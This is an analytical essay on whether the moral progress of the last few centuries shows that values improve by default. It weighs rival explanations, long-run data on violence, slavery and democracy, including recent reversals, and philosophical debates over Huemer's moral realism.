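# Historical moral progress as evidence that values improve by default

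## What the claim is and what would count as evidence for it

Moral progress is change for the better in a society's moral beliefs, norms or institutions. People who believe in it usually point to the last three centuries. In 1700 slavery was legal in much of the world, many European courts still tortured suspects, and women could vote almost nowhere. Since then every country has outlawed slavery, and most have given the vote to all adults. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) finds that no country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards. When he wrote, about half the world's countries were democracies.

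The claim is that values improve by default and will continue to improve. Here, "default drift" means the tendency of values to get better over time without anyone steering the overall process toward that result, even though individuals do push for particular reforms.

The claim has a strong form and a weak form. On the strong form, values tend toward the correct ones in almost any society, given enough time. Huemer holds a version of this view. He posits a "systematic tendency for human moral beliefs to become more accurate", and he explains the abolition of slavery partly by the injustice of slavery. On the weak form, values have tended to improve under the conditions of the last few centuries, such as rising incomes and economies that depended on the labour of most adults. Both forms fit the same history, but they support different forecasts when conditions change. Someone who accepts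 only the weak form can't predict how values will change in a new situation until they know which of the old conditions caused the improvement.

Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) defends an intermediate position, that certain mechanisms push societies toward improvement, but with no final state of perfection and no guarantee for any particular society. He complains that critics attack the idea that progress is inevitable and almost never say how reliable a tendency would have to be to count, whether more than half the time or 99%. Sauer expects progress to come in spurts, with change that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, after which a society may or may not start to improve again. If he is right, three centuries of improvement could be a single spurt.

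### What "moral progress" and "correct" mean

A historian can describe moral change without approving or disapproving of it, but calling it progress is a judgment that it was for the better. The philosopher Federico Bina argues that this judgment needs a stated standard. The usual minimal definition comes from Dale Jamieson, who says moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. Bina finds this too vague because it leaves open what makes anything better.

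Whether a historical change counts as moral progress depends on the standard used, more than the familiar examples suggest. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers how a total utilitarian might judge the past two hundred years. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, so extra happy lives count in a society's favour. By this standard, the shift to small families was arguably an enormous loss. If the American fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people.

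Philosophers also disagree about whether every welcome change is moral progress. Buchanan and Powell would not count a fall in disease as moral progress if a natural event had wiped out the germs. Sauer prefers a wider notion, arguing that nearly all such gains depend in practice on human cooperation. The narrower notion is more useful for asking whether values improve, because a vaccine can save millions of children without changing anyone's morals.

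Belief, law and behaviour can change separately. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under intense pressure from the US federal government, announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, so the rule changed before the belief did. People's treatment of animals has worsened while their beliefs about animals have improved. More people now grant that animals have moral standing, yet factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Behaviour can also improve without a change in moral belief. Violent crime in the United States fell after 1993, and Sauer attributes part of the fall to the 1970s bans on lead in cars and paint, since lead poisoning damages impulse control.

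Moral realists and antirealists can both talk about correct values. Realists think there are knowable moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, and that correct values match them. Antirealists deny that there are such truths, but can use "correct" for the values a person would endorse after full information and reflection. They need this idealisation because if "better" merely meant "what this person prefers today", values could improve only by moving toward that person's present tastes. They also have to say whose reflection counts, and Forethought doubts that people with different starting points would arrive at the same values. Still, both camps can ask whether values changed in response to good reasons and better information or for some unrelated cause. Sauer, for example, is an antirealist who believes that values drift toward improvement.

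Most of the changes at issue are shifts toward liberal values in Huemer's broad, nonpartisan sense: the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Huemer thinks nearly every ethicist today would accept these values. Many writers describe the same changes as growth in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter morally. The best-known account is Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which describes concern spreading from a privileged few across class, race and sex, and eventually to animals. Sauer objects that a wider circle is only one kind of progress, and often a by-product of other kinds, such as gains in wellbeing.

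### Five explanations and their forecasts

If values did improve, the truth-tracking explanation is that people came to see what is right through intuition, argument or experience. On this view, material conditions matter only insofar as they help or hinder thinking, and the trend should survive changes in those conditions as long as people remain free and able to reflect. There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examined one popular version, that many people reasoned their way to better moral beliefs, and concluded that the available evidence supports none of the empirical assumptions behind it.

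According to the bargaining explanation, those in power extended rights because excluded groups could threaten them, withhold labour or offer votes. It requires no moral insight. If it is correct, new concessions should stop when those groups lose their leverage, and old ones may erode.

Values can also spread through selection, because the groups or states that hold them grow, win or attract imitators. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War, and many countries gave up slave trading because Britain pressed them to. Forethought adds that liberal societies may have done better economically in the industrial and post-industrial age. If selection explains most of the past change in values, the values of whichever groups succeed under new conditions will spread next, and those values may not be liberal.

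In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson prefers the wealth explanation, that values became more liberal because people became richer, safer and better educated. He reports that richer nations score higher on one of the two main dimensions along which national values differ, that nations move up it as they grow richer, and that an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values. But the people within a nation who hold these values most strongly are no richer than their neighbours, so the effect seems to work on whole societies. If this explanation is right, liberal values will last as long as prosperity and safety do, and weaken if people become poor or frightened.

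The final explanation is contingency, meaning that the outcome depended on particular events and could easily have been different. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic had China been the first to industrialise, and much more authoritarian had Germany won the Second World War. This explanation provides no basis for predicting which way values will change. Habit and law may preserve past gains for a while, but no general force would restore them after a shock.

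All five can be partly true. A few people become convinced that a practice is wrong, a strike pressures the legislature into banning it, and neighbouring states copy the law. Wealth might even be the means by which truth-tracking works, if safe and educated people think more clearly about ethics. Predictions therefore depend on how much each cause contributed, which is hard to tell from periods when all the causes rose together. Oil revenue can separate wealth from bargaining power, because it can make a country rich while its rulers need the work of few of its people. The wealth explanation then predicts liberalization, whereas the bargaining explanation predicts the reverse. The two explanations would also give opposite predictions if AI did most of the work.

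### The self-endorsement problem

People who grew up with modern values will judge that history moved toward better values. If history had led to different values, people who grew up with those would have approved of them too. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates this worry with a random walk, a path on which every step goes in a random direction. If we measure progress only by closeness to the present, a random walk will also look like progress.

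In a random walk of 100 independent steps, for example, each equally likely to go one unit left or right, the typical (root mean square) distance from the endpoint is the square root of the number of steps remaining. This distance is 10 units at the start, 5 units after 75 steps and zero at the finish. An observer looking back from the endpoint would therefore see that the walk had, on average, moved steadily closer to it, although no step was aimed at it.

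Huemer, who firmly believes in moral progress, grants that it seems illegitimate to infer that one's culture is reliable from the correctness of the moral beliefs it instilled. Modern approval of today's values is therefore no evidence that values have improved, though they may have, and a better test is needed.

One option is to judge changes in values by older standards. Sauer argues that modern values grew out of earlier ones through learning, much as modern biology grew out of a religious view of nature that proved unsustainable on its own terms. But he also accepts that the present can look worse by past norms. A devout European of 1650, for example, would have regarded legal blasphemy as a disaster. A safer option is to judge by values that nearly all cultures share. *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (2021), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, cites research that finds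 norms of reciprocity, fairness and care for family almost everywhere, and a widespread regard for security. Falling murder rates easily count as progress by these shared values, but acceptance of gay people does not, at least not directly. In a 2020 Pew survey, 94% of respondents in Sweden and 7% in Nigeria said that society should accept homosexuality.

Another test, based on reflection, is whether people formed their values in conditions that favour clear thinking. In survey data, material security, education and access to information predict support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance better than a country's religion or region does. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth argues that we would expect good mathematics and science to arise in these same conditions, so the values that arise in them deserve more trust. His argument is only as strong as the analogy between moral and scientific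 knowledge. Comfortable people may think more clearly about tolerance, or they may just have less to lose by being tolerant. Rahel Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, proposes looking at the process of change itself, and treats progress as learning from experience and solving problems, with no fixed goal. This avoids assuming modern values at the outset, but a regime can also learn from experience how to persecute people more effectively.

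Another reply appeals to the testimony of the people affected. Enslaved people did not need modern values to object to slavery, and gay Nigerians who face prison or mob violence do not have to share Swedish attitudes to homosexuality to want this to stop. This is probably the best reply where it applies, but it does not apply to animals, which cannot testify. It also requires some moral judgement, because slaveholders had a stake in abolition too and would have testified against it.

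### A calculation with invented numbers

Accepting that slavery's end was an improvement doesn't establish what caused it. The broad trend is little help in deciding between explanations, for a reason that follows from Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Under this rule, a new observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probability under one to its probability under the other, so a trend that is about equally likely under both barely changes the odds.

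Suppose, using made-up numbers, that truth-tracking and bargaining start at even odds, and that a general liberalization of laws and attitudes had a probability of 0.8 if truth-tracking is right and 0.7 if bargaining is right. The new odds are 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14 to 1 in favor of truth-tracking. Three centuries of reform hardly change the odds because reform was likely under either explanation.

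Suppose we also observe a reform that benefits a group with no power to strike, riot or vote. If such a reform has a probability of 0.6 under truth-tracking and 0.2 under bargaining, the ratio is 3, and the odds rise to about 3.4 to 1 in favour of truth-tracking. If no such reform had occurred, the probabilities would have been 0.4 and 0.8, and the odds would have fallen to about 0.57 to 1, in favour of bargaining.

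The calculation treats the two explanations as rivals, although both could be true, and assumes that the observations are independent given either explanation. It also leaves out the other three explanations. If reform for the powerless also had a probability of 0.6 under the wealth explanation, the odds of that explanation against bargaining would rise by the same factor as truth-tracking's did, so evidence against bargaining is not automatically evidence that people saw the truth. The modern conviction that values have improved has a probability close to 1 under every explanation, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds don't change.

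### Observations that separate the explanations

Evidence is useful here when the explanations make different predictions about it. Reforms that left the reformers worse off are an obvious place to look, and British abolition is the best-known candidate. A real sacrifice is hard to square with the bargaining explanation, unless the excluded group could have inflicted something worse. The strength of such a case depends on whether the people who decided on the reform bore the losses themselves, and whether they expected to. It is weaker evidence against the wealth explanation, since a rich society can more easily bear losses for moral reasons.

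Reforms that help the powerless are hard to explain as concessions to threats from the people or animals they benefit. Small children and severely disabled people have little to bargain with, and animals have nothing. Many people now grant moral standing without asking whether a being can cooperate or retaliate, which Buchanan and Powell regard as a distinct development. The evidence should also include reforms that have not happened. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, Forethought notes, and chickens cannot organise or strike. Where a reform did happen, a more powerful group may have wanted it for its own reasons, and this should be checked.

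Convergence is strong evidence only if societies arrived at the same norm independently. Huemer lists when 49 countries abolished slavery, but if Britain pressured many of them to do it, the list contains far fewer than 49 independent cases. Even without contact, societies that grow rich in similar ways might reach similar values for that reason alone. The strongest evidence for truth-tracking would come from societies that had little contact and very different economies but settled on the same norm.

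Cases where a pressure has been lifted bear most directly on the future. If a group keeps its rights after losing its leverage, that counts against the bargaining explanation, and if a country stays tolerant after growing poor, that counts against the wealth explanation. The observation has to cover a long enough period, because a right that is still in force ten years after its holders lost their leverage may show only that laws are slow to change.

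## What long-run records show, and where they show reversals

The psychologist Steven Pinker assembled the best-known evidence of improvement in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the centuries. Huemer uses much of the same data in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. The data cover murder, war, torture, execution and slavery, so they record killings and laws rather than beliefs. Their quality varies a lot, and several of the trends have turned for the worse since Pinker wrote.

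### Homicide in Europe

By Huemer's figures, the European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Most such numbers are based on the work of the criminologist Manuel Eisner. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), Eisner collected about 390 estimates for the centuries before national statistics and found that rates fell by a factor of 10 to 50 from the fifteenth century to the twentieth.

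Medieval governments published no crime statistics, so historians estimate homicide rates from court records. In London in 1278, royal judges reviewed 145 killings from the previous 25 years, or about six a year. That is about 15 per 100,000 if the city had 40,000 inhabitants, but about 7 if it had 80,000. In smaller towns, a few deaths can change the rate greatly. One historian calculated a rate of 110 for Oxford in the 1340s, based on six or seven killings a year in a town of about 6,000. He had six years of records but dropped the two with the fewest killings because he believed they were incomplete. For Nuremberg, another historian left out every year without a recorded killing and got rates of 20 to 65. Keeping the years in which the city recorded other crimes gives an average of 7.5 over eighty years.

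Eisner argues that dozens of separate studies agree, and that no known error would bias all of them in the same direction. Medieval courts also missed many killings, so the true rates may have been even higher. His critics reply that researchers' expectations could cause such a bias, because those who expect a violent Middle Ages keep the high counts and explain away the low ones. The Oxford and Nuremberg cases support the critics, and the medieval starting level is quite uncertain.

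The evidence for the later decline is stronger. In Kent, an unbroken series of indictments from 1560 to 1985 shows a tenfold fall, from between 3 and 6 per 100,000 to between 0.3 and 0.7. Better medicine may explain part of the fall, since many people who died of infected wounds in 1600 would survive today.

Of all Pinker's trends, the decline in homicide has held up best. Most European countries reached their lowest recorded homicide rates around 1950, and Eisner found that rates then rose at least until he wrote. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* extends the series to 2023 by joining Eisner's estimates to death records from the World Health Organization. According to its summary, which Human Progress quotes in *Homicide rates have declined dramatically over the centuries*, western European rates were above 10 per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries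 and are around 1 now. Huemer's figure of 3 probably covers more of eastern Europe.

### War

Pinker's claim about war covers a much longer period. Huemer repeats the estimate that other humans cause 10 to 30% of deaths in societies without a state. The evidence comes from anthropologists' studies of seven such societies and from human remains at sixteen archaeological sites.

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected in 2013 that Pinker's list of prehistoric sites over-represents places where excavators had found many violent deaths. Pinker replies that he used every published estimate he could find. That is a fair reply to the charge that he picked cases to suit his argument, but it doesn't make the sites representative, because researchers are more likely to study violence at the site of a massacre than at an ordinary cemetery.

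The statistical objection concerns the decades since 1945, in which wars between major powers have been rare. A few enormous wars cause most war deaths, so a long quiet period can occur by luck while the underlying risk stays the same. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted models with a constant risk of war to the interstate wars of 1823 to 2003. He found that the peace since 1945 was not unusual under these models and would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. Pinker accepts that very large wars remain possible and says he described a past decline without promising a future one. Default drift is partly a forecast, so on that reading his data give it little support.

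The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, making 2025 the third deadliest year since 1989, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62% of battle deaths. Deaths from one-sided attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold to about 76,500, the highest since 1994, largely because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. But conflicts between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed fewer people than in any year since 2013.

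Even so, organised violence caused about 0.4% of the roughly 60 million deaths in 2025. If the estimates for non-state societies are even roughly right, the recent rise is small next to the long decline, but it weakens the idea that war between states was becoming obsolete.

### Torture, execution and slavery

The usual evidence for these practices is a list of the dates when states banned them. Medieval courts could sentence people to death for gossiping or stealing cabbages, and they tortured suspected witches to make them confess and name others. Over the past four hundred years, all of Europe and most of the world have abolished judicial torture. But a legal ban is a poor guide to what police and jailers do. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that governments increasingly use torture against political opponents, and that the situation has worsened substantially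 in 33 countries.

Executions show a similar gap between law and practice. Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) counts 113 countries that have abolished the death penalty completely and 145 that have done so in law or practice. Yet Amnesty's *Death sentences and executions 2025* records 2,707 executions, 78% more than in 2024 and the highest total since 1981. DW reports that Iran drove much of the increase. The count omits China, which Amnesty believes executes thousands of people. Only 17 countries carried out executions, in line with the low numbers since 2018, so executions can rise even when few countries carry them out. The United States executed 47 people, its most since 2009.

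Every country has now outlawed slavery, but a list of abolition dates leaves out some of the worst forced labour in history. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, yet historians usually estimate that about 18 million people passed through Soviet labour camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953. Nazi Germany put some 13 million foreigners to forced work during the Second World War. By comparison, slave traders shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic over more than three centuries, though that figure excludes the millions born into slavery. Neither the Soviet Union nor Germany had legalised slavery, so a chart of legal slavery shows a smooth decline through these decades.

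In *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin describes this as regress that followed abolition, with new ideologies to justify an old evil and new technology to extend it. He quotes the political theorist Jacob Levy, who makes the same point about genocide, arguing that the Nazis' murder of about six million Jews was something new and not simply a larger pogrom. If he is right, the Holocaust cannot be explained as an older form of cruelty that moral progress had not yet ended.

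Pinker responds to the twentieth century's death tolls by measuring deaths relative to world population. On this measure, he ranks the Second World War only ninth among history's worst atrocities, with a rebellion in eighth-century China first. But the figure of 36 million deaths for that rebellion comes from a fall in the population recorded by the Chinese census, and a government losing control of its territory may have failed to count people who were still alive. Someone who thinks values improve by default can also point out that the Nazi and Soviet regimes are gone. But Allied armies ended the Nazi regime, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted otherwise.

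Forced labour today is hard to compare with forced labour in earlier periods such as 1800, when there were no household surveys. Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, produced with the International Labour Organization and the International Organization for Migration, estimates that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. About 27.6 million were in forced labour, including 3.9 million in forced labour imposed by a state, and 22 million were in forced marriages.

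The total was about 10 million higher than the previous estimate, for 2016. Most of the increase came from forced marriage, which rose from 2.1 to 2.8 per thousand people, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million*. Forced labour rose from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand, a change too small to call a trend. Anti-Slavery International's *Reporter* (2026) still uses the 50 million figure, a century after the 1926 convention against slavery. Forced labour has probably stopped falling, if it was falling before, and its direction since 2021 is unknown.

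### Democracy

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections with checks on the executive and equal civil liberties. The scores depend on the judgement of scholars and country experts, and V-Dem recalculates the whole series every year, so scores for past years can change.

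How far democracy has fallen depends on whether the average counts countries, people or economic output. Nord and colleagues give all three:

| Average weighted by | Peak | Fall by 2025 | How far back the 2025 level goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (all equal) | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | lowest in over 50 years |

In 2005, 12 countries were becoming more autocratic and 27 more democratic. By 2025, 44 were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, and the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. The share of people living in autocracies rose from 50% to 74% over the same two decades. India, which V-Dem now classes as an autocracy, accounts for most of that increase, so it is weaker evidence of a worldwide change in values than it seems.

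A fall in the index may not mean that citizens' moral views have got worse, since leaders can weaken courts and newspapers that most voters still value. For the same reason, the earlier rise may not reflect an improvement in those views. Anyone who counts the spread of democracy after 1974 as evidence that values improve must also count its retreat as evidence against that claim.

### Racial restrictions on voting

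The clearest long record of reversal comes from the English-speaking world. In *Racial Restrictions on Voting*, Dharmapala (2024) examined the electoral laws of 131 jurisdictions, mostly British settler colonies and American states, between 1730 and 2000. He scored each jurisdiction 1 in years when its law restricted voting by race and 0 when it did not, leaving out years without an elected legislature. *Pan-Anglophone Data on Racial Restrictions on Voting* (2026), a blog note about a newer version covering 130 jurisdictions, contrasts the "cyclical pattern" of racial limits with the continuous decline of class-based ones.

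| Period | Share of jurisdictions with racial restrictions |
|---|---|
| 1730 | 58% |
| 1820s | over 70% |
| Early 1830s | under half |
| 1864 | 57% |
| Around 1870 | almost none |
| 1920s and 1930s | nearly half |
| 2000 | none |

Caribbean legislatures removed their racial restrictions on voting around 1830, and the Fifteenth Amendment banned such restrictions in the United States in 1870. New restrictions followed, although an observer in 1870 could reasonably have thought the matter settled. Queensland introduced one in 1872 and British Columbia in 1875, and the former Confederate states did the same after federal troops withdrew in 1877. The last restrictions in the dataset ended with apartheid in 1994.

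Some of the coding takes judgement. Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests that never mentioned race, and Dharmapala counts these as racial restrictions because the people who made them openly said that was their purpose. He does not count violence against Black voters, ordinary property requirements or the exclusion of women. The headline shares also give a small Caribbean island the same weight as New York, although weighting by population produces a broadly similar pattern.

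He attributes much of the variation to whether local settlers or a distant government controlled the vote. Before American independence, neither the northern colonies nor those that became Canada restricted voting by race. By 1835 more than 60% of northern US jurisdictions did, while the Canadian colonies, still under British rule, did not. In many states, free Black residents lost rights under American self-government, which histories of democracy usually treat as a gain.

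The two waves show that societies can write a reform into law and then lose it for generations, though they are too few to show that racial exclusion will return on a regular schedule. Such long losses are hard to reconcile with the strong form of default drift, unless "enough time" can mean a century or more.

### How the total depends on the moral view

In Forethought's essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say a utilitarian could list many losses from the last two centuries. These include smaller families, the huge growth in imprisonment, excessive caution about nuclear power and new medicines, consumer spending that does little for wellbeing, the recent retreat from globalisation, and factory farming. They accept that a utilitarian could dispute any of these. They also argue that people tend to overlook moral losses, because pointing one out often means defending a view that is now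 unpopular or taboo.

A religious conservative would draw up a different list. In *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), a letter to the Catholic Church on the value of human life, Pope John Paul II condemned the spread of legal abortion, euthanasia and contraception, and regretted falling birth rates in rich countries. He was especially troubled that people had come to regard as rights what they once regarded as crimes. But he also welcomed growing opposition to war and the death penalty, so his list partly agrees with the liberal one.

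The disagreements are large enough to change the total. The World Health Organization estimates that there are about 73 million abortions each year, more than deaths from all causes. If each one is the killing of a person, as the Pope believed, no fall in the murder rate could make up for them. Someone who gives an early fetus no moral standing will see legal abortion as a gain for women's freedom. Even someone who shares the Pope's view can't trace the long-run trend well, because nobody counted abortions in 1800.

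The decline of murder, judicial torture and legal slavery counts as improvement on all three views, so these are the best trends to use as evidence of progress. Anyone making a wider claim about values has to defend the moral view behind it.

### From past trends to forecasts

Long-run data can establish the direction, spread and timing of a change, and timing can sometimes rule out a cause. Serious violence in Europe began its long decline in the sixteenth century, well before industrial wealth or mass voting, so neither can have started it. Racial voting restrictions returned while Australia, Canada and the United States were growing richer, and democracy has declined since the early 2000s while average world income rose. Both reversals count against the simple explanation that rising wealth produces moral progress.

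The timing of a change usually fits more than one explanation. Eisner reviews several for the fall in homicide, including stronger states, greater self-control, the Protestant Reformation and modern individualism, and notes that scholars devised most of them after the fact. Charts also cannot establish that a change was for the better.

Two centuries is also a short record from which to predict the next two. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success from past results, treating every underlying success rate as equally likely at the start. On the generous assumption that values improved in each of the last four fifty-year periods, the chance of improvement in the next period is (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%, and the chance of improvement in all of the next four is 5/9, or 56%. If the period containing the Gulag and the Holocaust counts as a failure, these figures drop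 to 67% and 28%.

Even this calculation assumes that the same unknown chance applies in every past and future period. Someone who accepts only the weak form of default drift cannot assume this once conditions change.

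## The argument that values converged because they are correct

Michael Huemer treats the decline of slavery, torture and conquest as evidence for moral realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he is answering philosophers who offer debunking explanations of moral belief. A debunking explanation traces a belief to something unconnected with whether the belief is true, such as a gene that helped our ancestors raise more children. If every moral belief has a source like that, nobody knows any moral truths, even if there are some. Huemer replies that no explanation of this kind accounts for the direction in which moral beliefs have moved. His argument has five steps:

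1. Many societies have moved in a liberal direction on war, torture, slavery, women's suffrage, racial segregation and empire, especially in the last two centuries.
2. These changes fit together, because each of them follows from equal respect for persons.
3. Genes, cultural drift and local accidents cannot explain why so many changes fit together, except as a huge coincidence.
4. If liberal values are true and people can partly perceive moral truth, societies should slowly move toward liberal values.
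5. So the best explanation of the history is that liberal values are true and people have partly perceived this.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its conclusion no longer follows if another explanation accounts for the same history equally well without moral truths.

Huemer argues that liberal values form a unity by contrasting them with an invented doctrine, "schliberalism", which holds that fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and people may break their promises. Nobody would expect such a random bundle to be the moral truth. Liberal values are a more serious candidate because they support one another.

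Huemer also compares ethics with science. Societies began with very different beliefs about nature and gradually came to agree. Ancient Egyptians, for example, believed the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and medieval doctors blamed disease on an imbalance of four bodily fluids. Huemer sees the same pattern in ethics. Antirealists have long cited moral disagreement as evidence against moral facts, so he thinks they must accept growing agreement as evidence for them.

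### How people could perceive moral truth

Huemer defends rationalist intuitionism. An intuition here is how something seems to a person who considers it, before they reason about it. People know some things, such as mathematical truths, by thinking rather than observing, and intuitionists hold that the same ability gives us some moral knowledge. The ability is highly fallible. Huemer accepts that emotion, upbringing and evolved bias affect nearly everyone's moral beliefs, and that perhaps only a small minority of those beliefs count as knowledge.

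Progress comes from people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours. In 1689 John Locke argued against persecuting people for their religion, but he refused to tolerate atheists because he thought they had no reason to keep their promises. Huemer's explanation is that people find it much easier to move a short way from their society's views than a long way. Once toleration for believers was normal, a later generation could see the case for tolerating atheists. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than they lose, partly because only unusually clear thinkers notice what is wrong with an accepted norm, and clear thinkers argue better. They are also more likely to become writers, professors and politicians, whose opinions have more influence.

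The history of ideas gives this account only mixed support. Intelligent and influential people have often led opinion against reform. Huemer quotes Aristotle approving of wars to capture slaves, and Nietzsche and Zola praising war. Cleverness also helps people defend the status quo. The account needs evidence that cleverness helps reformers more than it helps their opponents, and Huemer offers none beyond general plausibility.

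He also has to explain how moral facts can help explain history if, like mathematical facts, they cause nothing. He answers that we can explain an event by showing that it was likely. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, so people would probably come to see it as unjust. People tend to abolish what they see as unjust, so they would probably abolish slavery. But this explanation assumes the strong form of default drift. That assumption is legitimate if nothing else explains the history as well, so the argument again depends on how good the rival explanations are.

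### Genes, coincidence and new moral premises

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, divides Huemer's case against antirealists into three challenges and tries to answer each.

The scope challenge is that evolution works too slowly to explain recent change. Racial segregation was legal in parts of the United States until the 1960s, and a politician who proposed it now would lose their career. No gene for racism died out in that time, and there is no sign that racists had fewer children. Hopster concedes the point but thinks it does little damage to antirealism, because most antirealists who appeal to evolution claim only that it shaped some basic tendencies, and attribute the rest to culture and reflection. He is right that this protects antirealism, but it also means evolution explains very little of the trend. Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral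 Progress*, compares citing evolved tendencies to citing the Big Bang, which is also part of the causal history of our attitudes but does not explain why they changed.

The core of Huemer's argument is that explaining each moral change separately relies on coincidence. Perhaps slavery declined because it suited farming better than industry. It would then be a coincidence that something else made women's suffrage popular at about the same time, and that yet another cause turned people against torture.

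The size of the coincidence depends on how many of the changes were independent. Huemer lists nine issues. As an illustration, if each issue was equally likely to move in a liberal or an illiberal direction, independently of the others, the chance of all nine moving in a liberal direction would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. If the issues instead formed three independent groups, with the issues in each group moving together, the chance would be 1 in 8. If a single cause moved all nine, it would be 1 in 2.

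Hopster gives good reasons to think they were linked. Campaigns against slavery and against racism overlapped, and the movements for racial and sexual equality in the United States influenced each other through their shared appeal to rights. Countries also copied and pressured one another. In 1948 they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they had negotiated together at the United Nations in response to a war that had affected much of the world. Many countries were also growing richer, healthier and more industrial, and societies that face similar problems often find similar solutions.

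These links explain why the changes went in the same direction better than they explain why that direction was liberal. Hopster admits this about the direct influences. To explain the direction, he relies on the practical problems of a globalising economy and on lessons from history, such as Europe's experience of Nazi rule. He also accepts that hindsight makes the trend look neater than it was. Someone who selects the changes that look liberal will find that they fit liberalism, but the growth of imprisonment and factory farming does not fit the pattern.

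The inference challenge is about where new moral premises come from. Suppose someone believes that we should respect the interests of people in our own tribe. To conclude that we should also respect the interests of outsiders, they need the premise that the two groups do not differ in any morally relevant way. Logic does not supply this premise, so Huemer thinks intuition must. Hopster's alternative is consistency reasoning, the habit of treating like cases alike. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but buys factory-farmed meat is under pressure to find a relevant difference, give up the objection to dog fighting, or stop accepting factory farming.

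Consistency reasoning shows how arguments can change minds without anyone perceiving moral facts, but it can move values in either direction. The dog owner can become consistent by caring less about dogs, and Hopster notes that many societies have become less inclusive. Something else has to determine the direction. He observes that moral change came more often from groups demanding what they were owed, and seldom from detached thinkers solving moral puzzles, though Huemer's theory would lead one to expect such thinkers.

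### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, builds a full alternative explanation on that observation. He argues that most people have always wanted decent treatment for themselves, and that societies become more liberal when ordinary people gain the power to insist on it.

His main evidence is that people seem to have done this before. In every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take orders from other men, and strict rules require people to share meat from large animals. Men who would otherwise be subordinates band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Farming later supported much larger populations, with rulers and armies that destroyed or absorbed the foragers they met. If ordinary people have been slowly recovering their position since then, modern liberalism is partly a return to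 old norms and required no moral discovery.

Cofnas adds that safer societies encourage empathy. When governments suppress violence, people become less used to it and more disturbed by it, so they object first to gruesome public executions and eventually to the death penalty. He argues that empathy does not track moral truth, because natural selection favoured it for helping relatives and exchanging favours. Some realists answer that empathy is one way we perceive that suffering is bad. Cofnas replies that they have to show this, and the history of values cannot settle it.

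His account fits the limits of liberal progress well. Foragers were fairly egalitarian within the group and often merciless to outsiders. Modern societies extend equality to most of their own citizens, but no mainstream politician proposes sharing a country's wealth with the whole world according to need. The US government spends less than 1% of its budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought this was too much and 6% too little. If people had come to perceive the moral equality of all persons, we would expect them to show more concern for foreigners, though Huemer can reply that the process is unfinished.

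Revolutions have had similar limits. After the French Revolution proclaimed the rights of man in 1789, Olympe de Gouges wrote a matching declaration for women. In 1793 the revolutionary government banned women's political clubs, and Gouges died in the Terror. Cofnas asks why the male revolutionaries failed to see that equality applied to women if they were perceiving a truth about it.

Self-interest explains why oppressed people want equality, but it doesn't explain well why anybody wants it for others. A majority that gains power may benefit from excluding a minority, as in the northern US states that took the vote from free Black residents. Cofnas's theory therefore relies heavily on empathy, and he concedes that this part is difficult to test directly. The evidence about foragers also comes mainly from twentieth-century groups, which may not resemble those of the distant past. But Cofnas's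 explanation is still about as good as Huemer's, which is enough to block Huemer's inference.

### Other kinds of realism

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) agrees that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument for robust realism, the view that moral facts do not depend on what anyone wants and cannot be reduced to natural facts. But he thinks the same history supports enlightened self-interest realism, which identifies moral truths with facts about how people can best achieve their own ends. If oppression eventually provokes revolts that hurt the oppressors, then fair treatment is in almost everyone's long-term interest. On this view, a society that becomes liberal out of self-interest is learning a moral truth.

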